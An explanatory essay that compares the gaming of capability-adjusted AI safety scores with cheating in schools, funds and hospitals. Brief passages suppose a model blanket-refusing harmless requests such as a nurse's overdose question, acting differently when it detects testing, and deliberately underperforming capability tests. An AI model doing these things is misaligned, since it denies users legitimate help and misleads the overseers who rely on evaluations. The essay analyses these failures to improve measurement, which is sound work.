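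Teachers sometimes describe cheating as teaching to the test. One Atlanta teacher credited his results to teaching to the test and to a practice book, but his proctor had watched him stand over the weaker students and read out ten to fifteen answers in a row. Investigators concluded that he had cheated.

An AI developer can do the equivalent of handing out the answers by training a model on the actual test items, or the equivalent of drilling by training it on material that closely resembles them. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of Chatbot Arena (the voting site also called LMArena), Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of drilling. They trained versions of a model on a fixed amount of data and varied the share that came from the site. Increasing that share from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test built from the same sort of questions,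 from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little to improve its performance on other tasks.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with a language model as judge, so the result is little evidence about rankings based on human votes. That is a fair defence of the leaderboard, but it doesn't extend to the many safety benchmarks that are also fixed sets of questions with an automatic judge. However, ArenaHard is not a safety test, and the size of the effect could be quite different on a safety benchmark.

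Gaming is also hard to define for safety scores, because developers are supposed to train models to refuse harmful requests, and a public benchmark is a convenient collection of them. Training on the benchmark is useful if the model also refuses the same requests in other words or formats. A tester can check this by writing a new set of requests and keeping it private, much as Chicago did with its retest, and by varying the format enough that drilling alone wouldn't help.

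### Credit for a blank

Jacob and Levitt's estimate excludes the widespread practice of filling in unanswered questions. The Chicago test had no penalty for guessing, and in many classrooms nearly every child's answer sheet ended in a long run of the same letter, evidently because somebody had filled in the blanks or told the children to. With four choices per question, filling in ten blanks adds about 2.5 marks on average for a child who doesn't know the answers.

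Blanket refusal exploits the same kind of gap in the scoring. A model that refuses everything gets full marks on a benchmark made only of harmful requests, just as a program that always answered "unsafe" got a respectable F1 score on R-Judge. If a model with a capability of 80 refuses every request that sounds at all risky, it can score 100 on such a test and have an adjusted score of +20. It would also refuse to answer a nurse asking about overdoses. Its capability score may hardly change, because few questions about algebra or contract law sound risky.

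Schools can penalize guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers. A safety benchmark can similarly penalize blanket refusal by including harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and counting refusals of them as errors. If the two kinds of request carry equal weight, a model that refuses everything scores 50%, the same as one that refuses nothing. Wang and colleagues found no sign that blanket refusal explained AgentHarm scores in their panel, but the models' developers were not competing on an adjusted AgentHarm ranking.

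### Publishing only the winners

A fund company can produce a good record by starting several funds privately and opening only the successful ones to the public, a practice called *incubation*. Evans (2010), in *Mutual Fund Incubation*, found that funds in incubation beat other funds by 3.5% after adjusting for risk, and attracted more money when they opened. Their performance advantage then disappeared. *Watch out for fairy tale returns* (Darden School of Business) describes a firm that incubated about a dozen funds, one of which returned 30%. Investors put over $2 billion into that fund, but its public performance was mediocre.

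Luck alone can produce a high estimated alpha. If twelve funds each have a true alpha of zero and a residual volatility of 6% a year, each estimated alpha has a standard error of about 3.5% a year after three years. The highest of the twelve will on average be 1.63 standard errors above zero, or about 5.6% a year. If only that fund is made public, the regression behind its alpha is still sound, but it can't account for the other eleven.

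*Star Creation* notes that some companies subsidised their trial funds as well as selecting among them, and ended the subsidies once the public had invested. Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, found that companies opened to the public many funds that had done badly in incubation, often in categories that attract a lot of money. Companies evidently choose funds they expect to sell well, which depends only partly on past returns.

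Singh and colleagues describe a practice close to fund incubation on Chatbot Arena. Developers could enter several versions of a model under private names, see how each scored, and publish only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, just before Meta released Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

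The size of the gain from testing multiple versions is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's operators object that the simulation just drew scores from a bell curve, so its result depends on how wide a curve Singh and colleagues chose. In Arena's own simulation, testing 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes raised the best score by about 11 points.

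In a live experiment, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap. They do, but a developer who publishes the higher score benefits from the noise whether or not the gap is significant. An interval of about ±21 points implies a standard error of roughly 11, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high. With more votes, the standard error might fall to 5. The best of 50 copies would then score about 11 points too high, as Arena calculated, so the two sides' figures are closer than they look.

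Arena makes two better points. First, versions of a model often really differ, and benchmarks are partly meant to help developers find the best one. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. The higher-scoring version may well have been better at pleasing voters, though that doesn't mean it was better at anything else. Second, new votes keep arriving after release, so luck affects a published score less over time. Arena promised that if more than 10 versions had been tested in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

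Software blogger Simon Willison thought the operators' first response skipped the real issue. The hidden scores would have helped outsiders judge how well each developer was doing.

Arena's second defence mostly fails for safety scores. If a developer runs a fixed benchmark on ten equally capable versions, with a standard error of 3 points, it can expect the highest score to be 4.6 points too high. No fresh votes will correct the figure in the launch announcement, and the adjusted score will include the whole error. A developer could also publish only its best benchmark result, since two safety tests can give results as different as those of AgentHarm and AgentDojo for GPT-5.4. This is not evidence that developers have selected safety scores in these ways, but outsiders could rarely tell if they had.

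Evans found that researchers could eliminate the bias in fund data by filtering on a fund's age or the date its ticker symbol was created, but not by filtering on its size. The corresponding rule for AI would be to ignore every safety score from before release and retest the released version on new questions. Singh and colleagues go further and want every tested version's score made public, with no option to withdraw it.

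### Losses that haven't happened yet

The fund manager's other method needs no secrecy about results. Imagine a fund that gains 0.5% in 99 months out of 100 and loses 60% in the other. Its average monthly return is

0.99 × 0.5% − 0.01 × 60% ≈ −0.1%

so it loses money on average. But the chance of 60 months without a crash is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. More often than not, then, the manager can show investors five years without a single loss.

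Alpha does not reveal the risk of a crash during those five years. If the risk-free rate is zero, the fund has a beta of zero and an alpha of 0.5% a month, or about 6% a year. Its returns never vary, so it also has no residual volatility. The honest manager in the earlier example needed 144 years to prove an alpha of 1%, but this manager passes any such test almost at once. An investor who put in $100 would have about $135 after five years and $54 after the crash.

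Fund managers can raise their measured performance by selling options, which amounts to selling insurance against a market crash. They collect premiums every month and rarely pay claims. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) derives the mix of options that maximizes the Sharpe ratio, a popular measure that divides a fund's average return above the risk-free rate by the standard deviation of its returns. This mix requires no skill, but it gives up the largest gains and accepts rare, very large losses.

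The Sharpe ratio can be raised this way because it treats an unusually good year as risk. To show how misleading the ratio can be, Goetzmann and colleagues imagined analysts who always knew which half of the firms in each industry would do better. These analysts never had a losing year between 1981 and 1999, but a fund that employed one for every industry would have had a Sharpe ratio of only 4.26, compared with an infinite ratio for the invented fund in its five quiet years.

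The manager of a Dallas hedge fund claimed the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry in 1998. He had reportedly told investors to expect steady monthly profits unless the underlying shares fell by more than 30%. His record seems to have come partly from selling insurance against large falls in share prices. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

In a later article, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, showed that managers can game many popular measures substantially, even when trading is expensive. Maillard (2017), in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, explains that they usually do it by taking risks that the variance of returns doesn't reflect. The 2007 article proposed a replacement, which Breaking Down Finance, in *Manipulation Proof Performance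 Measure (MPPM)*, sets out. With small corrections to the notation, it is

Θ = 1 ÷ [(1 − γ) × Δt] × ln{ average over all periods of [(1 + r) ÷ (1 + r_f)]^(1 − γ) }

Here r is the fund's return in a period, r_f is the risk-free rate, Δt is the length of a period in years, and γ is how strongly the investor dislikes risk. Θ is roughly the steady yearly return, above the risk-free rate, that such an investor would find as good as the fund's actual history. When γ is above 1, the exponent is negative, so a severe loss in one period adds a very large term to the average and lowers Θ.

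The table applies the formula to the invented fund, with γ = 3 and a risk-free rate of zero.

| History | Average monthly return | Θ, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60 months, no crash | +0.5% | +6% |
| 100 months, one crash | −0.1% | −25% |
| 60 months, one crash | −0.5% | −45% |

Θ is therefore "manipulation-proof" only in a limited sense. Across all the fund's possible five-year histories, its average Θ is far below zero, so a manager can't expect to gain by the strategy. But in the 55% of histories without a crash, Θ is +6%, the same as for a fund that safely earns 0.5% every month. Θ is calculated only from past returns, so it can't reflect a loss that hasn't occurred, however those returns are weighted.

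A safety benchmark can miss rare, severe failures in the same way. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one conversation out of 10,000. A benchmark with 500 typical conversations has a 95% chance of missing it, in which case the model gets the same score as one that never fails. In a million conversations a day, it would fail about 100 times. Testers would need about 30,000 typical conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Counting severe failures more heavily than mild ones, as Θ does with losses, is sensible, but it doesn't affect the score unless the data include a severe failure.

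A developer can do this without intending to. If it keeps whichever training methods raise the benchmark score, it will fix the failures that the benchmark tests for and may leave others unfixed. A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, in which case adding more questions of the same kind would not expose the problem.

Safety testers can put a model into a rare situation on purpose, thousands of times if necessary, provided someone has thought of the situation. Investors can't crash the stock market to see what a fund does, but they can ask to see its holdings, where a large position in crash insurance is visible long before it affects the returns.

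## How can the baseline be lowered or replaced?

People have lowered baselines by choosing an easy comparison, switching to an easier one afterwards, reporting data that distort the prediction, and holding back in the year that sets next year's target. Adjusting safety scores for capability gives developers a reason to make their models look less capable, which would gain them nothing in a raw safety ranking. If expected safety rises by a fixed 0.5 points for each point of capability, understating a model's capability by 10 points lowers its expected safety by 5 points and raises its adjusted score by 5, even though the model's behavior has not changed.

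A developer's gain from understating its model's capability is the slope times the understatement, so the incentive varies with the test. It is weak for resistance to human-written jailbreaks, where the slope is shallow. For the biosecurity questions the slope is negative, so a developer would gain by making its model look more capable.

### Choosing an easy index

American mutual funds have to compare their returns with at least one suitable market index, but they choose the index. Sensoy (2009), in *Performance evaluation and self-designated benchmark indexes in the mutual fund industry*, found that almost a third of actively managed, diversified funds named an index that did not match what they held. For example, a fund might hold small companies and name an index of large ones. Investors still put more money into funds that beat their named index, even when Sensoy controlled for performance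 measures that fitted the funds' holdings better.

Martijn Cremers, Jon Fulkerson and Timothy Riley estimated how much the mismatches improve funds' apparent performance. For each fund between 1991 and 2015, they looked for the index whose contents were closest to the fund's holdings. According to Swedroe's *How To Use Benchmarks* (2018), 26% of funds had a large mismatch, and for those funds the closer index returned 1.5% a year more than the prospectus index. Funds as a whole trailed the prospectus index by 0.33% a year, which could be chance, and the closer index by 0.78% a year, which probably isn't chance.

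The usual market, size, value and momentum factors explained only about a third of the difference in returns between the two kinds of index. Adding newer factors, such as one for profitable companies, raised that share to about 87%. A manager's four-factor alpha could therefore still include some of the advantage of being compared with an easy benchmark.

A mismatch does not prove that a manager chose the index to look good. Sensoy claims only that the evidence is consistent with a strategy to attract money. Sometimes a whole industry uses a poor index out of habit. *Credit Where It's Not Due*, a study of active bond funds, attributes the mismatches there partly to heavy reliance on one index, the Bloomberg U.S. Aggregate. The funds beat their stated benchmarks by 3% over three years, but those benchmarks tended to carry less market risk than the funds. The funds underperformed benchmarks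 that moved more closely with the funds' returns.

Chen, Evans and Sun (2025), in *Self-Declared benchmarks and fund manager intent*, found that the share of fund assets held by funds with mismatched benchmarks fell from 45% in 2008 to 27% in 2020, mostly because specialised funds switched to an index that suited them. They attribute this to better-informed investors, pressure from institutions and competition between funds. Among funds with a broad strategy, they found no link between a mismatched benchmark and flattering performance figures.

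### Replacing it afterwards

A fund that changes its index may also compare its *past* returns with the new one. The rules require the fund to show the old index for one more year, after which it can remove that index from the prospectus. Suppose a fund returned 50% over five years while its index returned 51%. If the fund switches to an index that returned 48.6%, its one-point deficit becomes a 1.4-point lead.

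In *Moving the Goalposts*, Mullally and Rossi (2025) collected funds' benchmarks by hand from their prospectuses and found that 1,050 of 2,870 funds changed a benchmark at least once between 2006 and 2018. On average, the indexes that funds added had returned 0.83% less than their existing ones over the previous year, 2.39% less over five years and 4.81% less over ten. Mullally and Rossi summarised an earlier version of the study in a CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *How Mutual Funds Change Benchmarks to Manipulate Performance*.

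ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Loophole Lets Funds Mislead Investors on Performance* (2022) reports that the indexes funds added had returned 5.56% less over five years than the best-fitting index. Funds tended to pick investment styles with low past returns, and then a low-return index within the style. A change of strategy might explain the choice of style. It doesn't explain the choice of a low-return index within that style, because a fund that needed a new comparison after changing strategy should choose an index that resembles the best-fitting one.

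Funds that charged high fees, sold through brokers, or had been doing badly and losing investors were more likely to make these changes. They continued to underperform their peers, but funds that changed benchmarks attracted $70 million more over the next five years than funds that did not. The extra money may not all be due to the new index, since a fund trying to stop an outflow may also spend more on marketing.

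These results seem to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that changes mostly corrected mismatches, probably in part because the two studies counted different things. Chen and colleagues counted 662 changes among 3,706 funds, according to Alpha Architect's *Self-Declared Benchmarks and Fund Manager Intent*. Mullally and Rossi report an average of 2.27 changes for each fund that made any, or roughly 2,400 changes in a smaller sample. Many funds list several benchmarks, so a fund could correct its main one and also add one that makes its performance look better.

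Mullally and Rossi propose that funds compare each year's return only with the index they named at the time. A fund could still change its index for future returns, but it could not use hindsight to choose one for past returns. The rule would not stop a fund from naming an easy index at the start and keeping it, the practice Sensoy described.

### Smoothing the returns

An analyst can ignore the index in a fund's prospectus and calculate alpha against one she chooses. The fund's choice of index then doesn't affect her result, but errors in the fund's returns still can, because she uses those returns to estimate beta.

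Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for wealthy investors and institutions, often hold assets that rarely trade, so at the end of the month somebody may have to estimate their prices. Suppose a fund has a true beta of 0.8 and no skill, and the market returns 8% a year above the risk-free rate. Each month the fund reports the average of this month's true return and last month's.

| | True returns | Reported returns |
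|---|---|---|
| Average yearly return above the risk-free rate | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Beta, measured from monthly returns | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Predicted return | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| Alpha | 0 | 3.2% |

Averaging each month's return with the previous month's delays returns but doesn't change their long-run average. Only half of the fund's response to a market move appears in the right month. The other half appears a month later, when the market's move is unrelated, so the regression treats it as noise. Measured beta halves, and the return no longer attributed to the market is counted as alpha. The fund also looks less volatile, because averaging two unrelated months lowers the standard deviation of its returns by about 29%.

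In *Do Hedge Funds Hedge?* (2001), Asness, Krail and Liew found signs of such delays in monthly hedge fund returns from 1994 to 2000. They corrected for the delays with methods developed for the shares of small companies, which also trade infrequently. One method adds the previous month's market return to the regression as a second baseline factor. In the example, the fund would have a slope of 0.4 on the current month's market return and 0.4 on the previous month's, which add up to the true 0.8. After the corrections, hedge funds as a group had earned no more than their market exposure would have.

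A simpler fix is to use yearly returns. Only one month's returns then straddle the boundary between years, so measured beta in the example rises to about 0.77 and the false alpha falls to about 0.3%. AdvisorAnalyst's *Hedge Funds* describes a later analysis that used yearly returns from 1994 to 2014 and found a small but statistically significant alpha. This is modest evidence of skill because it rests on only about 20 independent observations, but it suggests that delayed prices do not explain all of hedge funds' earnings.

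Delays also arise without any intent to mislead, and an investor has to correct the alpha for them either way. If a bond last traded on the 12th, a manager who uses that price on the 31st may have no better one. Getmansky, Lo and Makarov (2004), in *An Econometric Model of Serial Correlation and Illiquidity in Hedge-Fund Returns*, considered several reasons why one month's hedge fund return tends to resemble the last, and judged that the most likely was investment in assets that seldom trade. Asness and colleagues don't settle whether the delays are intentional, though they note that a lack of fresh prices gives managers some freedom in valuing their holdings.

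### Holding back this year

Schools can lower a future baseline by teaching less well now. Starting in 1996, North Carolina paid a bonus to a school's principal and all its teachers if the school's average scores beat a target that depended on the same children's scores the year before. A very good year therefore raised the next year's target. Economists call the resulting temptation to hold back a *ratchet effect*.

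A school's temptation to hold down this year's scores depends on how much of the extra learning lasts. If extra effort raises a class's average by 0.10 standard deviations and half of that gain survives to the next test, next year's score will be 0.05 higher. If the target rises by 0.7 for each extra point of prior score, it goes up by 0.07, so the next bonus becomes slightly harder to win. If the target rose by only 0.5 per point, the two effects would cancel.

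*The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability* (Macartney, 2016) looked for ratchet effects by comparing schools that keep children for different lengths of time. Fifth grade is the last year in a K-5 school, so high scores there raise the target for the middle school the children attend next. A K-8 school keeps its fifth graders for three more years and has to beat the higher target itself. If schools respond to this incentive, fifth-grade scores should be higher in K-5 schools than in K-8 schools.

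Different families may use the two kinds of school, so a direct comparison would be unfair. Macartney instead measured how the gap in fifth-grade scores changed after the bonus began. He then subtracted the change in the fourth-grade gap, which removes any trend that affected both grades equally.

The bonus moved fifth-grade scores in favour of K-5 schools by 4.7% to 5.9% of a standard deviation compared with K-8 schools. Compared with K-6 schools, which keep children for only one more year, the effect was 3.9% to 5.6%. These gaps are fairly large, since published estimates of the standard deviation of teachers' effects range from 8% to 15%.

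Macartney attributes more than half of the effect to teachers' effort and a smaller part to principals moving teachers between grades. He inferred effort from scores rather than observing it, but he checked and rejected several other explanations, including families changing schools. He suggests making targets depend less on prior scores. That would reduce the reason to hold back, but it would also make targets harder to reach for schools with weaker students.

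### Sicker patients on paper

Hospitals supply more direct evidence, because the baseline is something they write down. Around 1990, New York State began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients had been. For a death rate, a good result is a low one, so a hospital benefits from a *high* prediction:

adjusted death rate = (actual deaths ÷ expected deaths) × state average

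Expected deaths depend on conditions such as lung disease and heart failure, which the hospital reports for each patient. Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld found in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (1995) that the recorded share of bypass patients with chronic lung disease rose from about 7% to about 17% between 1989 and 1991, and the share with congestive heart failure rose from about 2% to about 8%. Patients' real health is unlikely to have changed that much in two years.

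Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (1994) that the adjusted death rate fell 41% between 1989 and 1992, from 4.17% to 2.45%. The actual death rate fell 21%, from 3.52% to 2.78%. For both figures to be right, expected deaths per patient must have risen by about a third, so roughly half of the adjusted improvement came from the rise in the baseline.

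Some of that rise may have been legitimate. Surgeons may have begun to operate on sicker people, and hospitals had little reason to record every illness carefully before the state used the records to judge them. If a patient really has lung disease, recording it makes the prediction more accurate. More complete records and exaggerated ones both raise the recorded rate of illness, so only a comparison with patients' medical charts can distinguish them. Even honest improvements in record-keeping make comparisons over time misleading and favour the hospitals that improve their records first.

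The same question arises in Medicare Advantage, where private insurers cover older Americans and the government pays more for enrollees with more recorded illness. In *Upcoding* (2020), Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton examined whether these insurers record more illness than traditional Medicare would for the same people. Comparing the records of the two programs' patients would not show this, because the patients themselves may differ in health.

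Geruso and Layton looked at whole counties instead. When people move from traditional Medicare to a private plan, the overall health of the county's older residents does not change. Suppose average recorded illness is 1.00 under traditional Medicare and private plans record 10% more for identical people. If the plans' share of a county grows from 20% to 40%, the county's average rises from 1.02 to 1.04. They used such changes to estimate that private plans produced illness scores 6% to 16% higher than traditional Medicare would have for the same people.

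Many of the extra diagnoses may be real, since doctors in traditional Medicare often have no financial reason to list every condition. But the government sets the payment for each diagnosis using traditional Medicare's sparser records. If it applies those payments to fuller records, it overpays even when every diagnosis is true. The baseline works properly only if the people being scored keep records the same way as the people whose records set the prediction.

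### Could a developer understate capability?

AI developers could use several of these methods, but they have had little reason to do so for the sake of an adjusted safety score, because hardly anything depends on such scores yet.

The easiest way to lower the baseline would be to choose the capability benchmark after seeing the results. Suppose a developer runs five benchmarks on a common scale, each measuring the model's general capability with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 5 points. The lowest result will on average be about 5.8 points too low. If the developer reports only that result, and the baseline rises by 0.5 points for each point of capability, the adjusted safety score will on average be about 2.9 points too high. A fixed composite leaves much less room for this kind of selection, because each benchmark counts for only a small part of it.

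A developer can similarly choose which harness's score to report. GPT-6 Astra's two published scores on ARC-AGI-3 are 37 points apart, and both come from real runs of the test. A developer could quote the higher score to customers and the lower one in a safety report without stating anything false.

A developer could also choose the models in the comparison panel. As in the earlier example, adding one capable but unsafe model can flatten the line enough to lift another model's adjusted score above zero. Anyone who chooses the panel can look for one that has this effect, much as a fund can look for an index with low past returns.

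Weak *elicitation* would be harder to detect. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example by improving its instructions, giving it suitable tools, or allowing it more time and attempts. A developer that did little of this would report a low capability score, and outsiders could not easily tell whether it was trying to understate capability or just saving money. As with New York's hospital records, a later rise in the score could come from a real change or from more thorough measurement. A model could also deliberately underperform on a capability test, lowering its baseline even if its developer had done everything properly.

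Commercial incentives mostly discourage AI developers from understating capability. Customers pay for capability, and a high score helps attract investors and staff, so giving up 10 points of reported capability for 5 points of adjusted safety would usually be a bad trade. Hospitals had no comparable reason to make their patients look healthy, and a teacher earns nothing extra when her students arrive with high scores. Understated capability therefore seems a smaller danger for AI than overstated illness was for hospitals.

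This protection has limits. North Carolina's K-8 schools appear to have held back in the baseline year even though that year's bonus also depended on high scores. A developer that trails its rivals on capability and sells its models as safe may care more about its adjusted score than its capability score. Tests of dangerous abilities are another exception, because a high score can oblige a developer to add safeguards or delay a release, and few customers would pay extra for it. Including such tests in the baseline would give the developer a second reason to report a low result.

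The commercial incentive also works only if everyone sees the same score. An evaluator could enforce this by using the highest capability score the developer has published on a comparable test. A developer that wanted a lower baseline would then have to advertise a lower score. Alternatively, the evaluator could run the capability tests itself, as Wang and colleagues did. This prevents selective reporting, though a standard set-up may understate some models' capabilities more than others'.

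Mullally and Rossi's proposed rule would also work for AI with little change. Before testing, the evaluator would publish the capability composite, the harness, the number of attempts and the comparison panel. If it later adopted a better composite, it would still display the original adjusted scores.

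## What happened when decisions were based on adjusted scores?

Teacher evaluations that included value-added scores improved teaching in a few school districts, but a national push for stricter evaluation brought no measurable gain for students. In finance, alpha has been more useful for discrediting expensive fund managers than for identifying good ones. No developer, evaluator or regulator appears to base decisions on capability-adjusted safety scores yet, and these scores would be the wrong basis for deciding whether to release a model.

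### Students as adults

A district that selects teachers by value-added assumes that higher test scores lead to better outcomes in adulthood. *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2013) tested this by linking the school records of about a million New York children to tax records from their early adulthood.

Having a teacher one standard deviation better for a single grade raised a student's chance of being in college at 20 by 0.82 percentage points (the average was 37%) and her earnings at 28 by 1.3%. The teacher's effect on her test scores mostly faded within a few years, so the later benefits would not have shown up in her scores.

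Chetty and colleagues estimated that replacing a teacher in the bottom 5% with an average one would add about $250,000 to a class's lifetime income in present value, or about $9,000 for each child in a class of 28. Selecting teachers on three years of noisy scores would reduce the gain to $185,000. Bonuses to keep good teachers would barely cover their cost, because most of the money would go to teachers who would have stayed anyway.

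These figures come from comparing children in different classrooms, which works only if the controls capture every relevant difference between the children. The researchers called this "a very strong assumption" and checked it with the staff-change method. That method gave nearly the same effect on college attendance (0.86 points), but its earnings estimate was too imprecise to be useful, so the $250,000 figure relies on the weaker classroom comparison.

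Rothstein had no tax records for North Carolina, so he used high school outcomes. With the original method, he estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in teacher value-added raised the graduation rate by 0.34 percentage points and the share of students planning to attend college by 0.60. But teachers with high value-added also tended to have richer students with higher prior scores. When he controlled for these differences directly, the estimates fell to 0.22 and 0.36. When he instead used changes in teaching staff to estimate the effects, controlling for prior scores cut the effect on college plans from 0.61 to 0.41, and the effects on all five of his outcomes were no longer statistically significant.

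Chetty and colleagues replied that this control wrongly removes part of the teachers' effect, because prior scores and value-added share some test data. They also pointed out that the North Carolina estimates were imprecise. The 0.41 has a standard error of 0.24, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.88, which includes both zero and the 0.86 from New York. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, though, because one measures plans to attend college and the other measures attendance. Rothstein's results leave the size of the long-run effect uncertain but don't show that it is zero.

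A more important uncertainty for policy is whether value-added would predict students' later lives as well once teachers' jobs depended on it. Chetty and colleagues warned that it might not, and repeated the warning in *Response to Rothstein (2014) on "Revisiting the Impacts of Teachers"*.

### A threat at 249 points

Washington, D.C., tied teachers' jobs and pay to their scores. Its IMPACT system, which began in 2009, rated each teacher from 100 to 400. The district dismissed teachers who scored below 175 and gave those between 175 and 249 one year to improve. Teachers who scored 350 or more received bonuses of up to $25,000, and two such years in a row could bring a permanent raise of up to $27,000 a year.

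*Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (Dee and Wyckoff, 2013) compares teachers just above and just below these cutoffs. A teacher with 249 points faced dismissal, while one with 250 faced no penalty. The two are probably about equally good, so a later difference between them is probably due to the threat of dismissal.

The threat of dismissal raised voluntary departures by 11 percentage points, an increase of more than 50% over the usual rate. Teachers who stayed improved their ratings by 0.27 standard deviations. Among teachers near the upper cutoff, the prospect of a permanent raise improved ratings by 0.24 standard deviations.

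It is less clear how much of this was due to value-added. Value-added made up half the rating of reading and mathematics teachers in grades 4 to 8. But about 83% of general-education teachers had no individual value-added score, and classroom observations made up three-quarters of their rating. The results held when Dee and Wyckoff left out the teachers with value-added scores, so the study mainly supports evaluation with serious consequences. In several earlier experiments, including one in Nashville that offered up to $15,000, bonuses tied to test results alone had no detectable effect.

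The What Works Clearinghouse (2014), a federal service that reviews education research, decided that the working paper did not meet its standards. The paper lacked the information needed to check whether teachers on either side of a cutoff were alike to begin with. Dee and Wyckoff (2015) later published the study in a policy journal with the same main estimates.

The district came to rely less on value-added. *Is Effective Teacher Evaluation Sustainable?* (Dee, James and Wyckoff, 2019) reports that the district reduced the weight on individual scores because they made teachers anxious, and dropped a school-wide score that teachers felt they could not influence. When a new test arrived in 2014–15, the district suspended individual value-added for two years. Over a period that included those two years, dismissal threats still led more low-rated teachers to leave, and there was some evidence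 that those who stayed improved.

### The national reforms

Between 2009 and 2017, 44 states and Washington, D.C., overhauled teacher evaluation, largely because the Obama administration offered them grants and exemptions from federal targets. Most of the new systems combined classroom observations with some measure of students' progress. Because states introduced the systems in different years, *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg, Brunner et al., 2025) could compare changes in states that had a new system with changes in states that did not.

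A 2023 working paper by Bleiberg and colleagues found that state reforms to teacher evaluation had no effect, on average, on test scores, high school graduation or college enrolment. Its estimates rule out gains as small as 0.017 standard deviations in test scores and 1.2 percentage points in graduation or enrolment. By the paper's rough estimate, public schools were spending about $2 billion a year on evaluation.

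This is strong evidence against the reforms as states carried them out, but weaker evidence against value-added. Advocates had expected gains from schools replacing their worst teachers, but schools rarely did. Fewer than 1% of teachers received an unsatisfactory rating. Simulations cited in the working paper imply that even dismissing 10% to 20% of teachers in their first years would have produced gains of only 0.01 to 0.02 standard deviations. The published estimates can't rule out gains in the lower half of that range.

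Bleiberg and colleagues suggest several other reasons for the failure, including political opposition, overstretched administrators, and the lack of higher pay to offset reduced job security. A few places that other researchers had already identified as successes did seem to improve. According to The Hechinger Report, an early draft found gains in about six states and losses in about six others. Some states would move in each direction by chance, and the later working paper found little sign that stricter systems did better.

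### The statisticians' warning

The American Statistical Association issued its statement in April 2014, while many states were introducing these systems. According to a summary by the National Council on Teacher Quality (NCTQ), its main concerns were that value-added may not predict students' long-run outcomes, that using it for high-stakes decisions is risky, and that teachers account for only 1% to 14% of the variation in students' progress.

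Teachers can matter a good deal even though most differences between students have other causes. If test scores have a standard deviation of 1, teachers who account for 1% of the variance have effects with a standard deviation of 0.10, because 0.10² = 0.01. At 14%, the standard deviation is about 0.37. The 0.10 figure is close to the teacher effects in the earlier examples, and Chetty and colleagues found lasting benefits from effects of about that size.

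Opponents of value-added often cited the American Statistical Association's statement as if it rejected any use of value-added in accountability. The Shanker Institute's *A Quick Look At The ASA Statement On Value-Added* disputed that reading, and the association's press release (2014) mentions both strengths and limitations. In *Discussion of the American Statistical Association's Statement (2014) on Using Value-Added Models*, value-added researchers agreed with parts of the statement but argued that later work had largely resolved some of its concerns.

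Federal pressure ended in December 2015, when Congress passed the Every Student Succeeds Act, which barred the education secretary from dictating how states evaluate teachers. The National Council on Teacher Quality counted 43 states that required evaluations to include student growth (value-added or simpler measures) in 2015, and 30 in 2022. In 2024, New York dropped its requirement to use test results and gave districts until the 2031–32 school year to change over, so old and new systems coexist there in 2026. Texas, by contrast, expanded a program in 2025 that gives districts extra money for teachers who do well on student growth and classroom observations.

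### The Houston ruling

From 2011–12 to 2015–16, Houston's school district could dismiss teachers over evaluations that gave value-added scores a large weight (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*). The software company SAS calculated the scores with a proprietary program called EVAAS. Seven teachers and their union sued in 2014, because neither the company nor the district would let them see the data and code behind their scores.

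In May 2017, magistrate judge Stephen Smith allowed part of *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* to go to trial. The Constitution protects public employees with a right to their jobs from losing them by mistake, and they can't contest a mistake they have no way to find. *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017) quotes the ruling's finding that teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores.

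Smith did not find that the scores were wrong, and he rejected the teachers' separate claim that using value-added at all was irrational. A federal court in Tennessee had reached a similar view in 2016. According to Midpage's summary of the Houston case (2017), the Tennessee court treated value-added as a blunt but permissible tool.

The Houston scores also depended on one another. The district had told teachers that correcting one score would require paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's scores. A teacher who wanted to verify her own score would therefore have needed her colleagues' data too.

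The case settled before trial. *Incident 96*, an entry in a database of harms involving AI, reports that the district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. According to the national teachers' union AFT, the district agreed in the settlement not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge. The problem here was secrecy, and the evaluations may still have helped students. Dee and colleagues list Houston among the districts where some evidence suggests that they did.

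### Where investors' money goes

Investors' purchases and sales of funds offer clues about which adjusted scores they use. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen reasoned in *Assessing Asset Pricing Models Using Revealed Preference* (2016) that investors who judge funds by a particular alpha should put money in when it is positive and take money out when it is negative. They counted how often each model's alpha matched the direction of the flow. Jensen's alpha, which uses the market as its only factor, matched most often, but less than two-thirds of the time.

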